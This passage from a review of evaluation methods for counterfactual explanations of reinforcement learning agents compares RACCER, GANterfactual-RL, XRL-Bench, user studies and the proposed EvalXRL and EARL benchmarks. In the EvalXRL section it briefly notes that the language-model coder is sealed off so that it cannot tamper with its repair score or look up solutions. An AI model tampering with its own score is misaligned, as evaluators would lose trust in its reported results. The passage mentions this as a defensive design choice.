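| Frozen Lake, trained | Validity | 0.46 | 1.0 | **0.808** |
| Frozen Lake, trained | Realistic | **1.0** | 1.0 | 0.808 |
| Frozen Lake, undertrained | Validity | 0.20 | 1.0 | **0.435** |
| Frozen Lake, undertrained | Realistic | **1.0** | 1.0 | 0.435 |

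For the trained agent on the dragon grid, RACCER no longer leads on realism, and on Frozen Lake the other method does better. RACCER still leads on validity in all four cases, but by a smaller margin.

A realistic state is of little use if the agent still does not choose the target action there, so the share of queries with an answer that is both valid and realistic is more informative. For RACCER, this share equals its coverage. For GANterfactual-RL on the dragon grid with the trained agent, it must lie between 0.34 and 0.58, depending on how much the valid and realistic states overlap. RACCER's 0.754 is above that range, and it also scores higher on this measure in the other three cases. RACCER therefore does better on these tasks, though by less than the published 1.0 suggests.

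Gajcin and Dusparic have a reply to the charge of low coverage. In 80 of the 123 unanswered cases on the dragon grid, they found that a well-trained agent would never play the target action, so there was nothing to find. Only 43 failures remain, or 8.6% of all queries. On Frozen Lake, 72 of the 77 unanswered cases were of this kind, which leaves five. (The paper gives those five as 0.0125% of the queries, but five out of 400 is 1.25%.)

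If the 80 impossible queries are left out, RACCER answers 377 of the remaining 420, or 90%. The rival method's validity may also change, because some of its failures were probably on those same queries. The rival gave about 290 valid answers, so its validity on the 420 queries could be as high as 69% if none of those answers was for an impossible query. Leaving out the impossible queries therefore helps both methods, and RACCER stays ahead.

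But whether these queries are impossible depends on what counts as an answer. In the earlier example of a dragon in the rightmost column, RACCER has no state to return for LEFT, because the dragon can't move during a game. Still, "the agent would have moved left if the dragon had been on the left" is a sensible explanation for someone who only wants to know what the decision depended on. GANterfactual-RL and the debugging tool STACHE can both move the dragon. Dropping such queries from a test therefore amounts to requiring that a counterfactual be reachable.

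### An earlier version with other rivals

In an earlier version of the paper, from 2023, Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER on chess and on a dragon grid with several kinds of tree and no walls. They compared it with two baselines they built themselves, not with GANterfactual-RL. Both baselines looked for small, plausible changes, as classifier methods do. One was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters states and keeps the best. The other used RACCER's tree search but optimized the classifier measures.

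On that dragon grid, RACCER scored worse than the genetic algorithm on proximity, sparsity and plausibility. It changed 3.2 features on average, compared with the genetic algorithm's 2.0, and its coverage was 73.4%, compared with 74.6%. It scored better on path length and stochastic uncertainty. A reader of this version would conclude that RACCER gives up some similarity in exchange for easier paths, but the 2024 version would lead them to conclude that it is better at both.

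The rival with the same tree search was a useful control because it differed from RACCER only in its goal. It answered just 56.8% of the queries on the grid. Gajcin and Dusparic think it kept choosing SHOOT because a shot leaves the features unchanged, and so it reached too few different states. GANterfactual-RL differs from RACCER in its search, its goal and the input it was designed for, so we cannot tell from the later comparison which of these caused the difference in results.

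The scoring also changed between the versions. RACCER's reachability score on the dragon grid fell from 0.41 in the first to 0.13 in the second (lower is better), but the maximum path length rose from 5 actions to 20. If the program divides path length by this maximum, the average path grew from about 2.1 actions to 2.6. The earlier version also measured the cost of each path, which was the same for every method on the grid. Policy fidelity later replaced this measure.

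### Did RACCER's explanations help people more?

For the 2024 version, Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people for a study on the dragon grid and kept the 121 who passed attention checks. Of these, 58 saw explanations from GANterfactual-RL and 63 from RACCER. Each participant studied two agents in turn, one that walks around walls and one that chops them down. For each agent, they saw ten states with counterfactuals for CHOP and SHOOT, then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without help.

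The RACCER group predicted 76.19% of the actions correctly and the GANterfactual-RL group 70.94%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0185) but is only about one more correct answer out of 20. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either method helped, or whether GANterfactual-RL's explanations misled people. Gajcin and Dusparic did select states with realistic counterfactuals, so the GANterfactual-RL group didn't see the impossible pictures. They do not mention a similar filter for validity, so some of the explanations that group saw may have been false.

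Participants then chose which agent they would use to keep costs down and which to finish quickly. The RACCER group chose correctly in 53.17% of cases and the other group in 58.62%, which was not a significant difference. Guessing would give 50%, so neither group clearly understood which agent suited which purpose. Huber and colleagues had found the same with Pacman.

People rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, more detailed and more complete, but not significantly more actionable, although RACCER was designed to give advice people can act on. Participants rated seven qualities, and testing seven differences raises the chance of a false positive. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by seven, after which only the result for usefulness (p = 0.0057) remains significant.

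The 2023 study, which had 46 participants, used a different task from the later study and compared RACCER with a different method, a genetic algorithm. Participants had to pick the sequence of actions the agent would take, and they were right 56.52% of the time with RACCER and 23.04% with the genetic algorithm. That gap of 33 percentage points shrank to 5 in the later study, but so much had changed between the two studies that nobody can say why.

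### One training run may not be typical

The comparison used one trained agent and one undertrained agent for each task. Reinforcement learning programs start from random settings and make random choices while they learn, all of which depend on a number called the seed. With a different seed, the same program may produce a noticeably different agent.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained an agent ten times to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. When they split the ten runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves looked as if they came from two different algorithms (p = 0.0016). This is one of 126 possible splits, so it shows that five-run averages can be misleading, but not how often they are. Results also varied with the code used. Three published implementations of the same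 algorithm, with the same network size, produced average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on this task.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs, but the median score took 50 to 100 runs to stabilize. The published scores ranked the algorithm OTR above DER, but DER may have been better.

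More recent results are similar. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, three runs were too few to rank the methods. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree with each other, but the next 17 contradicted them. Fixing the seed removes this variation but doesn't show how a method performs with other seeds. In *GzDRL* (2026), five training runs with the same seed produced identical agents, while runs with different seeds varied by about 7% in their final return.

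These studies measure how well agents perform, but an explanation can vary even when performance does not, as Kostrzewa and Zięba showed with retrained classifiers. In a related example, *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning by measuring how much behaviour depends on the reasoning. Three runs with the accuracy reward scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110. Scores varied more between runs than between the two rewards, so a single run of each could have made either reward look better.

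Testing both methods on the same agents removes part of this noise. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) sets out the general form of this design, in which researchers hold the seed fixed across the alternatives and compare results within each seed. If A and B are the scores of two methods, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so pairing helps when agents that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. Here are invented validity scores for five agents that differ only in their seed.

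| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Method B | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Method A can be better than method B for every agent and still appear worse if the two are tested on different agents. For example, if one group tests A on agent 3 and publishes a score of 0.50, and another tests B on agent 2 and publishes 0.71, B appears to be far ahead. Gajcin and Dusparic avoided this mistake by testing both methods on the same agent. But they used only one agent of each kind, so they can't tell whether the next agent would give the same difference.

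The large gaps in their results, such as 1.0 against 0.58 for validity, would probably remain after retraining, since RACCER's validity is fixed by design. The small gaps are less certain. For example, GANterfactual-RL's validity on the dragon grid was 0.58 for the trained agent and 0.55 for the undertrained one, but with 500 queries each, the choice of queries alone could easily produce that difference.

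### Which faults would a common task cure?

Some of these problems come from the task, some from the rules of the comparison, and some from disagreement about what an explanation is for.

| Fault | What would cure it |
|---|---|
| One side chose the game and wrote the rule for realism | A common task |
| A method for images had to run on grids | A common task that offers both images and lists of features |
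| Unanswered queries dropped out of the averages | A common protocol |
| States without a known path got the worst score | A common protocol, with a fixed search for paths |
| The rival's tuning and data cleaning are unclear | A common protocol |
| Each result rests on one agent | A common protocol, with several trained agents |
| RACCER optimises the measures that score it | Neither |
| The methods differ on whether a counterfactual must be reachable | Neither |
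| Good scores may not help people | Neither |

A common task would do little to fix the faults in the middle of the table. The algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues compared had all played the same 26 games under the same limit on training. But CURL's published score was its best during training, while others were taken at the end of training. This made CURL look better than DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, DER scored far higher than CURL's published result.

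Researchers have to know a protocol's measures to take part, so the protocol can't prevent them from optimising those measures. This is harmless if the measures capture what users need. RACCER's measures do so for someone who wants to bring about the target action, but not for a developer who is debugging the agent. A benchmark could report separate results for the two purposes, but the results would not show which purpose a particular user has.

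Evidence from people is needed to link scores to understanding. On the dragon grid, RACCER led by 42 points in the published validity scores, but by only 5 points when people predicted the agent's actions, and it had no lead when they chose between agents. The participants saw only selected states, so the two sets of figures don't describe quite the same explanations. Even so, a large gap in computed scores does not guarantee a large gap in what people learn.

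## How close do existing evaluation efforts for explainable reinforcement learning come?

Explainable reinforcement learning aims to make agents' behaviour understandable, and counterfactual methods are a small part of the field. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which reviews more than 250 papers, calls counterfactual methods under-represented. A test built for the wider field could be used to evaluate them if it can score a counterfactual.

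An older survey with the same title, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), called for two kinds of benchmark. A type-based benchmark compares explanations of one form, such as decision trees that imitate an agent. An objective-based benchmark sets a task and accepts any form of explanation that helps with it. According to the survey, both need human participants. Researchers have since proposed tests of both kinds, though some don't involve human participants.

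### XRL-Bench: which features mattered?

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides six games, a trained agent for each, recordings of the agents' play, seven explanation methods and five measures. One game is an online basketball game from NetEase, the games company where the team works. Each state in it consists of 520 numbers, and the agent has 52 actions. The other games are Lunar Lander, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Flappy Bird, Breakout and Pong. Because the trained agents are saved, two research groups can explain exactly the same agent.

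XRL-Bench accepts only one type of explanation, a list of scores for how important each feature of the state is to the agent's action. All five of its measures depend on these scores.

| Measure | What the program does | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | Blanks out the most important features and checks how often the agent still picks the same action | Lower |
| AUM | Does the same with the least important features | Higher |
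| PGI | Adds a little noise to the most important features and measures how much the agent's output changes | Higher |
| PGU | Does the same with the least important features | Lower |
| RIS | Alters the state slightly and compares the relative change in the explanation with the relative change in the state | Lower |

The first four measure fidelity, meaning how well the explanation matches what drives the agent. This fidelity is unrelated to RACCER's policy fidelity. RIS measures stability.

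The measures disagree even when the agent and the data are fixed. On Cart Pole, the method TabularSHAP ranked first of seven on both AIM and AUM, but sixth on PGI and fifth on PGU. Xiong and colleagues developed TabularSHAP themselves, and it had the best result in seven of the eight AIM and AUM comparisons on games whose states are lists of numbers. They explain its weaker results on PGI and PGU by arguing that small perturbations lack a solid theoretical basis. If they are right, two of their five measures are unreliable. They also ranked the features both with and without regard to the sign of the importance value, and reported whichever gave the better score.

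XRL-Bench puts counterfactual methods in a separate category and includes none of them. A researcher could convert a counterfactual into the required list by giving every changed feature a 1 and every other feature a 0, but the conversion would lose most of its content. On the dragon grid, the answer to "why not CHOP?" was that the wall would have to be a tree. The converted explanation would record only that this square matters. The measures also cannot test validity, because they do not take a target action into account. To calculate AIM, the program would blank out the square. If a blank stands for an empty square, the agent shoots, and the explanation gets credit for a change of action even though the agent still does not chop.

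Xiong and colleagues also describe a case that none of their measures would capture. In the action game Naraka: Bladepoint, NetEase's computer-controlled fighters attacked twice before using a certain skill, while expert players attack once. TabularSHAP showed that the agent had not used the skill after the first attack because the game marked it as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a bug in which the game did not register that the fighter was still on the ground after an attack. After they fixed it, the agents learned the expert sequence. This is a single success reported by the method's inventors, but a developer would care more about this kind of benefit than about a good AIM score.

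### Measuring what people can do

Xiong and colleagues left out human participants because testers differ in skill, cost money and tend to favour simple explanations. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also distrust people's opinions of explanations, but recommend testing what people can do after seeing one. They propose five measures for debugging an agent.

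| Measure | What the participant has to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict what the agent will do next | Participants may guess correctly, and one action reveals little about a long task |
| Goal | Pick the agent's overall goal from a list | Researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | Say what the agent is trying to do over the next few actions | Nobody has an agreed definition of a sub-goal |
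| Counterfactual policy | Find a change to the state that would alter the agent's action | Checking that a change is the smallest possible takes a lot of computation |
| Time taken | Answer any of the questions above | Times vary a great deal for other reasons |

Gyevnar and Towers illustrate these measures with a small invented world in which a soldier protects a villager from skeletons. For the counterfactual measure, a participant might have to choose between removing a skeleton, removing a bridge and moving the villager. Moving the villager is a correct answer because the soldier would have time to attack the closest skeleton if the villager stood three squares nearer.

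Gyevnar and Towers point out that this measure suits counterfactual explanations badly. A counterfactual explanation of the soldier's move would already say that the villager had to be nearer, so the participant could copy the answer without understanding anything. Researchers can avoid this by explaining some states and asking about others, as Gajcin and Dusparic did in RACCER's user study, where people predicted actions. The test then measures whether people can generalise from the examples.

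For people who work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring the team's score, how long it takes and how often its members get in each other's way. They also recommend that every study include a control group that sees no explanation, though in some studies this group could instead see a plain description of the agent's next action.

Their paper sets out measures but includes no results or shared set of agents. It describes the lack of standard benchmarks as a separate obstacle that would prevent comparisons even if everyone adopted objective measures.

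### Identifying an agent's goal

In October 2025, Towers, Du and colleagues put the goal measure into practice in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms Pacman with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for every step it survived. The fourth lost points for every step it stayed alive, so it tried to die quickly.

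For each question, the 100 participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and chose which of the four goals that agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, which gave 400 answers per method. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Afterwards, participants rated each method from 1 to 5.

| What participants saw | Correct | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
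|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during its training | **53.0%** | **3.23** | **3.56** |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map of what most influences the next action | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Only the video was clearly better than guessing for all four goals. The reward chart came second mainly because people using it identified the agent that tried to die 50.5% of the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy with the chart works out to about 30%.

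The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. People rated the reward chart lowest for both ease and understanding, although it came second in accuracy. They felt they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, but they were right 24 percentage points less often with the sentence.

People's confidence in individual answers was little better as a guide to accuracy. With the video, accuracy rose from 31% for answers that people marked "unconfident" to 60% for those they marked "very confident". With the sentence about the next action, people were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of those were correct. With the reward chart and the saliency map, confidence had no clear relation to accuracy. Confidence tracked accuracy mainly when the explanation helped, and researchers could not have told from confidence alone when it did.

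The video's lead warrants some caution, partly because Towers had helped to develop both of the top-performing methods. The study also had no group that saw a randomly chosen clip of the agent playing, so part of the video's benefit may come just from watching the agent play. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the survey confusing, that four questions per method are few, and that they included no attention checks after the opening stages.

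None of the four methods was counterfactual, but the test could include one. A counterfactual picture does not state the agent's goal, so it would not reveal the answer. Huber and colleagues had already used counterfactuals in a similar Pacman study. Towers and colleagues have published their agents, goals and survey data. To add GANterfactual-RL, a team would mainly have to choose a target action for each moment, since the existing questions do not include one.

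### Do computed scores predict human understanding?

To answer this question, researchers need both computed scores and human results for the same explanations, but they rarely collect both. Towers and colleagues cite a review in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar figure for counterfactual research in general. In a survey of 100 studies, 21% tested their explanations on people, and only 7% used people to compare different methods.

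The studies of agents that both computed scores and tested explanations with people had mixed results. The method with the better computed scores helped people clearly more in Huber's Pacman study, only slightly more in RACCER's, and no more in ACTER's. Each study tested only two explanation methods with people, so the computed and human rankings would agree half the time by chance.

XRL-Bench and the goal study have one method in common, the saliency map SARFA. In XRL-Bench's image tests, SARFA had the second-best PGI of five methods on Pong but the worst AUM on Breakout. In the goal study, people who saw its maps did no better than guessing, and their most common answer was wrong for every goal. A map can accurately show what influences the next action without revealing the agent's goal, so this result does not prove that XRL-Bench's measures are wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that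 the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from those the neural network relies on. A more faithful map would not remove such a difference.

Computed scores help find false or impossible explanations, but there is little evidence that they can rank the rest by how much people will learn from them.

### EvalXRL: repairing a broken agent

The Naraka case suggests another test, which is whether a developer can use an explanation method to repair a broken agent. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a benchmark, EvalXRL, with a language model as the developer. Gyevnar is a co-author, and the proposal fills a gap in his earlier list, which included task completion as a measure of teamwork but not of debugging.

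EvalXRL was still only a design in August 2026. The paper contains no results, and a search of the preprint server arXiv for a later pilot found only that paper.

Rachum and colleagues plan to damage an agent on purpose by changing its training program or its environment. A language model that can write and run programs, called the coder, then receives the damaged agent, the source code and one explanation method. The coder can retrain the agent and can use the method as often as its budget allows, changing the settings to test each new idea about the fault. A separate, sealed program measures the repaired agent's performance, and neither it nor the coder has internet access, so the coder cannot tamper with the score or look up the solution.

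There are three planned environments.

| Environment | Task | Planned faults |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure Grid | Collect treasures worth 10 or 1 and avoid pits worth −5 on a six-by-six grid | Clipped rewards, so that large and small treasures look the same; a step penalty that rewards staying near small treasures; a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99; large treasures worth only 1.5 |
| Datacenter Cooling | Keep servers cool while limiting energy use and wear | A sensor that reads 5°C too high; training in summer and use in winter; a reward that the agent can exploit by switching settings back and forth |
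| Traffic Light Control | Manage the signals at several junctions | Training in quiet periods and use at rush hour; a reward that the agent can exploit by switching signals back and forth |

One of these faults is a discount factor that is too low. Suppose a small treasure is one move away and a large one, with a reward of 10, is four moves away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the large treasure is worth 10 × 0.99³ = 9.70 to the agent, far more than the small one. With a discount factor of 0.3, it is worth only 10 × 0.3³ = 0.27, and the agent prefers the small treasure. This behaviour is sensible given the lower discount factor, so the fault is hard to spot by watching the agent play.

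Rachum and colleagues plan two controls. In the first, the coder gets no explanation method and has only the source code, the agent's parameters and the environment. In the second, called the cheat oracle, the coder gets a description of the fault in plain language. The results with an explanation method should usually fall between those of the two controls.

### How the repair score works

The repair score is the share of the lost performance that the coder restores:

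repair score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken),

where P_clean is the performance of an undamaged agent. The program sets negative scores to 0 and scores above 1 to 1.

Suppose the broken agent scores 20 points and the undamaged one scores 100. With an explanation method, the coder gets the agent back to 76 points, for a repair score of (76 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.7. Without any method, the coder gets it back to 60 points, for a repair score of 0.5. The method's credit is the difference, 0.2. Subtracting the unaided score keeps the method from getting credit for faults that a capable coder could find without help.

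The credit can be negative. If the coder reached only 52 points with the method, the repair score would be 0.4 and the credit −0.1. If the coder made the agent worse, lowering its score to, say, 10 points, the formula would give a repair score of −0.125, but the program would record 0, as if the coder had changed nothing. Rachum and colleagues therefore plan to report the values before this cutoff too.

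A method can also get little credit because the fault was too easy to find. If the coder scores 0.95 without an explanation, even a perfect one can add only 0.05. As language models get better at finding faults unaided, the benchmark will probably need harder faults.

Rachum and colleagues plan at least six runs for each combination of fault and method, and will set the exact number after a pilot. Six may be too few. If repair scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25 (an invented figure), the difference between two averages of six runs would have a standard error of 0.25 × √(2/6) = 0.14. A credit of 0.2 would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero, so chance could easily produce it. Thirteen runs each would reduce the standard error to about 0.1.

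### The three hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that different methods help with different faults. Suppose reward decomposition adds 0.3 when the rewards are clipped and nothing when a sensor is wrong, while a counterfactual method does the reverse. Both have an average credit of 0.15, so the average would not help a developer choose between them. To test this hypothesis, Rachum and colleagues will shuffle the names of the methods within each fault many times and check whether the real results show more structure than the shuffled ones. If they do, a single ranking of explanation methods would not make sense.

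Rachum and colleagues' second hypothesis is that the cheat oracle will score highly but not always perfectly, because a coder that knows the fault may still fail to repair it. The shortfall would show how much of the difficulty lies in repair rather than diagnosis.

Finally, Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make the coder do worse on at least one fault than it does with no method. An explanation can be true and still mislead. For example, a saliency map might correctly show that the cooling agent relies on one temperature sensor, and the coder might then retrain the agent to ignore that sensor instead of correcting its reading. They will test dozens of combinations, so they plan to use a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

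Rachum and colleagues list "counterfactual analysis" among the methods they expect to test first, but they describe it as comparing the agent's actions or rewards with alternatives. This is closer to COViz, which team member Yotam Amitai helped develop, than to a search for a counterfactual state. The design also allows for RACCER or GANterfactual-RL, since the coder could call either as a tool. The repair score would show whether the counterfactuals were useful for repairs, but not whether they were valid, plausible or reachable.

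### Can a language model stand in for people?

Domnich and colleagues tested whether language models can reproduce people's opinions of counterfactuals. They wrote 30 scenarios, many based on the Adult dataset and a diabetes dataset, and 206 people rated each one for qualities such as feasibility, completeness and trust. Without training on these ratings, the best model matched them in up to 63% of cases. Accuracy reached 85% after training on some of the ratings, with the ratings grouped into three levels.

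This result is promising for anyone who needs ratings, but the scenarios concerned classifiers, not agents. The goal study also raises doubt, because its participants' ratings did not reflect how well the explanations worked. Even a model that predicted those ratings perfectly would have ranked the sentence about the next action well above the reward chart.

EvalXRL avoids this problem because its language model has to use the explanation. Rachum and colleagues also argue that the result would matter even if it did not hold for people. They cite a survey that found that the main users of explanation tools were engineers debugging their own models, and language models now do some of this work.

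Rachum and colleagues are nevertheless cautious about substituting the coder for a person. Language models read structured text differently from how people read pictures, so a method could help the coder but not a human developer. The researchers think a method that fails with the coder will probably fail with people too, because the coder is a fairly literal reader. This is doubtful for visual methods, because a person may see at once from a series of pictures that a ship never moves, as participants did in Olson's study, while a language model could miss it. Rachum and colleagues call EvalXRL "a filter, not a substitute" until they have checked the coder's verdicts against those of about 12 experienced programmers, as they propose to do.

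They raise three other problems. The language model may have seen similar faults in its training data and recognise them without an explanation. They plan to test this by describing a fault's symptoms to the coder before giving it access to the environment. The score also depends on a method's packaging, since clear instructions and good examples could help the coder as much as a better algorithm. Finally, the faults are artificial, so success with them may not carry over to errors in real projects.

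A good score in one kind of test does not guarantee success in another. Rachum and colleagues cite AuditBench, a test of tools for uncovering hidden flaws in language models. In AuditBench, tools that scored well on their own often failed to help a program that used them to investigate.

Cost is the main argument for using a language model instead of people, but the saving depends on the task. The goal study paid 100 people £5 each, or £500 before fees, which is affordable. Repairing an agent requires a skilled programmer and takes much longer. Testing nine faults under each of four explanation methods and two controls, with six runs each, would require 324 repair sessions, and few research groups could pay people for that many.

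### A benchmark made for counterfactuals?

Two searches of arXiv found no benchmark made specifically for counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning agents, though they may have missed work that appeared elsewhere or uses different terms. The closest match was EARL, the software library that Gajcin and colleagues released in August 2026 and tested on their bike-sharing simulation.

| Effort | Tasks | Explained agents | What it scores | Results | Can it score a counterfactual state? |
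|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRL-Bench | Six games | One per game | Importance of features, with five computed measures | Seven methods | No |
| Gyevnar and Towers | One invented example | None | People's predictions, teamwork and time | None | Yes, with care that the explanation does not contain the answer |
| Goal study | Ms Pacman | Four, with different goals | Whether people identify the goal | Four methods, 100 people | Probably, but nobody has tried |
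| EvalXRL | Three planned | Deliberately damaged | Performance after repair | None | Only by its usefulness for repairs |
| EARL | Bike sharing | One | Counterfactuals, with computed measures | Four methods | Yes |

EARL fixes two of the faults in the earlier comparison of RACCER and GANterfactual-RL. It includes a version of GANterfactual-RL that takes lists of features, so the method no longer has to treat a grid or a table as an image. The paper also reports the size of that version's networks and the amount of training data. All the methods use the same interface to the agent, so a researcher can replace the agent without rewriting the methods.

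The test is narrow. The agent moves bikes between five stations, and each state has 38 features, such as the number of bikes at a station and the weather. Gajcin and colleagues chose 100 of the 306 states that occurred during a run, favouring those where the best action was much better than the worst. They counted any state in which the agent did something different as a counterfactual, rather than setting a target action.

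That choice makes the task much easier. An action consists of a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to and a number of bikes up to 10, which gives about 250 combinations. Moving six bikes instead of seven counts as a different action. All four methods had a coverage of 99%, whereas RACCER had answered only about three-quarters of the queries on the dragon grid, where each query named an action.

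| Measure | Better if | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Higher | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Proximity | Higher | **0.567** | 0.557 | **0.567** | 0.560 |
| Sparsity | Lower | 0.69 | **0.31** | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Plausible | Higher | 82% | **100%** | **100%** | **100%** |
| Seconds per counterfactual | Lower | **under 0.001** | 191 | 35 | 71 |

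RACCER changed fewer features than GANterfactual-RL, as Gajcin and Dusparic had also found on the dragon grid and Frozen Lake. This is the most consistent result in comparisons of the two, although all the comparisons come from the same research group. The ranking on proximity is less stable. The text of the EARL paper says that RACCER did slightly better than the other methods, but RACCER has the lowest value of the four in the paper's published results. The four values differ by at most 0.01, so the methods seem about equal.

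The published results leave out validity, on which GANterfactual-RL had done badly before, and RACCER's three path measures. They therefore show how similar and plausible the counterfactuals are, but not how hard they would be to bring about. Gajcin and colleagues also did not test the explanations on people, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

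## What would a usable benchmark have to contain?

Furman and colleagues built CEL, their classifier benchmark, on three principles: a fixed protocol, broad coverage of methods and measures, and open code that others can rerun and extend. A benchmark for agents needs all three, plus things that classifier researchers get from a shared dataset or don't need, such as trained agents and a simulator. Published papers have proposed some of these parts. The others are inferences from faults in earlier comparisons.

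| Requirement | Problem it addresses | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Environments with several goals, competing objectives and chance | Atari agents pursue a single score in games with little chance | Proposal by Gajcin and Dusparic |
| Published agents, both good and flawed | Groups that train their own agents explain different agents | Xiong and colleagues publish one agent per game; Rachum and colleagues propose flawed ones |
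| A fixed list of queries, with the unanswerable ones marked | RACCER left 123 of 500 queries unanswered, and 80 of those may have had no answer | Inference |
| A simulator that can start from any state | Without one, it is hard to check how an agent could reach a counterfactual | Inference |
| Fixed formulas and a fixed description of each state | "Stochastic uncertainty" has three meanings in three papers | CEL does this for classifiers; inference for agents |
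| Scores over all queries, always with coverage | Unanswered queries dropped out of RACCER's averages | Inference |
| Simple baselines | A method for images had to serve as the rival on small grids | Rachum and colleagues propose a control without explanations; the rest is inference |
| Separate tracks for states, action sequences and policies | Methods that answer different questions have no common scale | Inference from the survey's fifteen kinds of question |
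| A reusable test on people | Participants had a different task in almost every study | Gyevnar and Towers propose measures; the fixed set is an inference |

### Tasks and agents

Benchmark designers should check that each objective changes what the agent does, because in some tasks with two objectives, only one matters in practice. In the bike-sharing simulation that Gajcin and colleagues used, the agent loses 100 points for every missing bike and 0.01 for every bike it moves. The penalty for one missing bike therefore equals the penalty for moving 10,000, so the agent has almost nothing to balance.

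The tasks should also include both numerical and categorical features. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that most counterfactual methods for classifiers cannot handle categorical features, and that goals and events are usually categorical. A benchmark with only numerical features would not reveal this weakness.

A benchmark should publish its trained networks, because a shared training script is not enough to give every group the same agent. For example, EARL, the library by Gajcin and colleagues, trains a new agent with standard settings if the user does not supply one. Two groups that both rely on this default may end up explaining different agents.

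The benchmark should also include several copies of each agent, trained with different seeds. Ten would be feasible, though Agarwal and colleagues needed 50 to 100 runs for stable scores. At RACCER's speed on the bike-sharing task, 100 queries for each of ten agents would take about 53 hours. GANterfactual-RL generates counterfactuals almost instantly, but it has to be trained separately on each agent's behaviour, which would take about 160 hours for ten agents.

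### Queries and baselines

Automatic rules for choosing "important" states can produce a lopsided list of queries. In RACCER's user study, Gajcin and Dusparic first tried a common rule that selects the most informative moments of play, but the right action in most of those moments was SHOOT. If 18 of 20 test states were like that, a participant who always answered SHOOT would score 90% without understanding anything. Gajcin and Dusparic changed the rule to get a wider range of states. A fixed list should include every action the agent uses and a few it never uses.

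A method should return nothing for the queries that have no answer. The benchmark should therefore report both the share of answerable queries for which the method returned a valid answer and the share of unanswerable queries for which it returned nothing. Both rates are needed because a method that never answers would get a perfect score on the second and zero on the first.

The simplest baseline for a counterfactual state is the most similar recorded state in which the agent takes the target action. Olson and colleagues used a version of this, and on small tasks an exhaustive search can provide another baseline. Tests on people also need a group that sees no explanation, because explanations may not help. Rachum and colleagues cite ALMANACS, a 2023 test of explanations for language models, in which no explanation method beat the condition without explanations.

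### Three tracks and a test for people

In the track for states, a method receives a state and a target action and returns another state. In the track for action sequences, it could receive a recorded episode and an outcome to avoid, such as a crash, and return a changed sequence of actions. The program would replay that sequence many times and count how often it avoids the outcome. In the track for policies, the method could receive an agent and a desired return, and its score would depend on how little it changed the agent's action probabilities. Reachability applies only to the first track, since the other two don't involve getting from one state to another.

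A reusable user study would have fixed states, questions, instructions and correct answers, and researchers with a new method would supply only the explanations. Participants could be asked to predict the agent's actions, as in RACCER's study. Researchers would also have to recruit their own control group, which sees no explanations, because people recruited in different years or from different websites may differ in skill.

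Such a test needs more people than most studies have recruited. Suppose that individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an invented figure) and that one method's true advantage is 5 points, about what RACCER's study found. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 / 5)² ≈ 141 people.

That is more than twice as many as in either group of RACCER's study.

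### What existing software could supply

The free software package Gymnasium could provide the common interface. The paper *Gymnasium* (2024) presents it as a maintained standard with many built-in environments. A program starts an episode, sends an action, and receives the next state and a reward. These operations don't put an environment into an arbitrary state, so a benchmark would have to add that function to each task, as Gajcin and colleagues did for their bikes. They also wrote a function that prepares the state in the same way during training and explanation.

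The package comes with a tutorial on training agents, *Frozenlake benchmark*, from the Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains reinforcement learning software. The tutorial's settings include the map size, the random seed and the number of training runs. Because it is about training, it has no queries or explanations, but it shows which settings a benchmark has to record.

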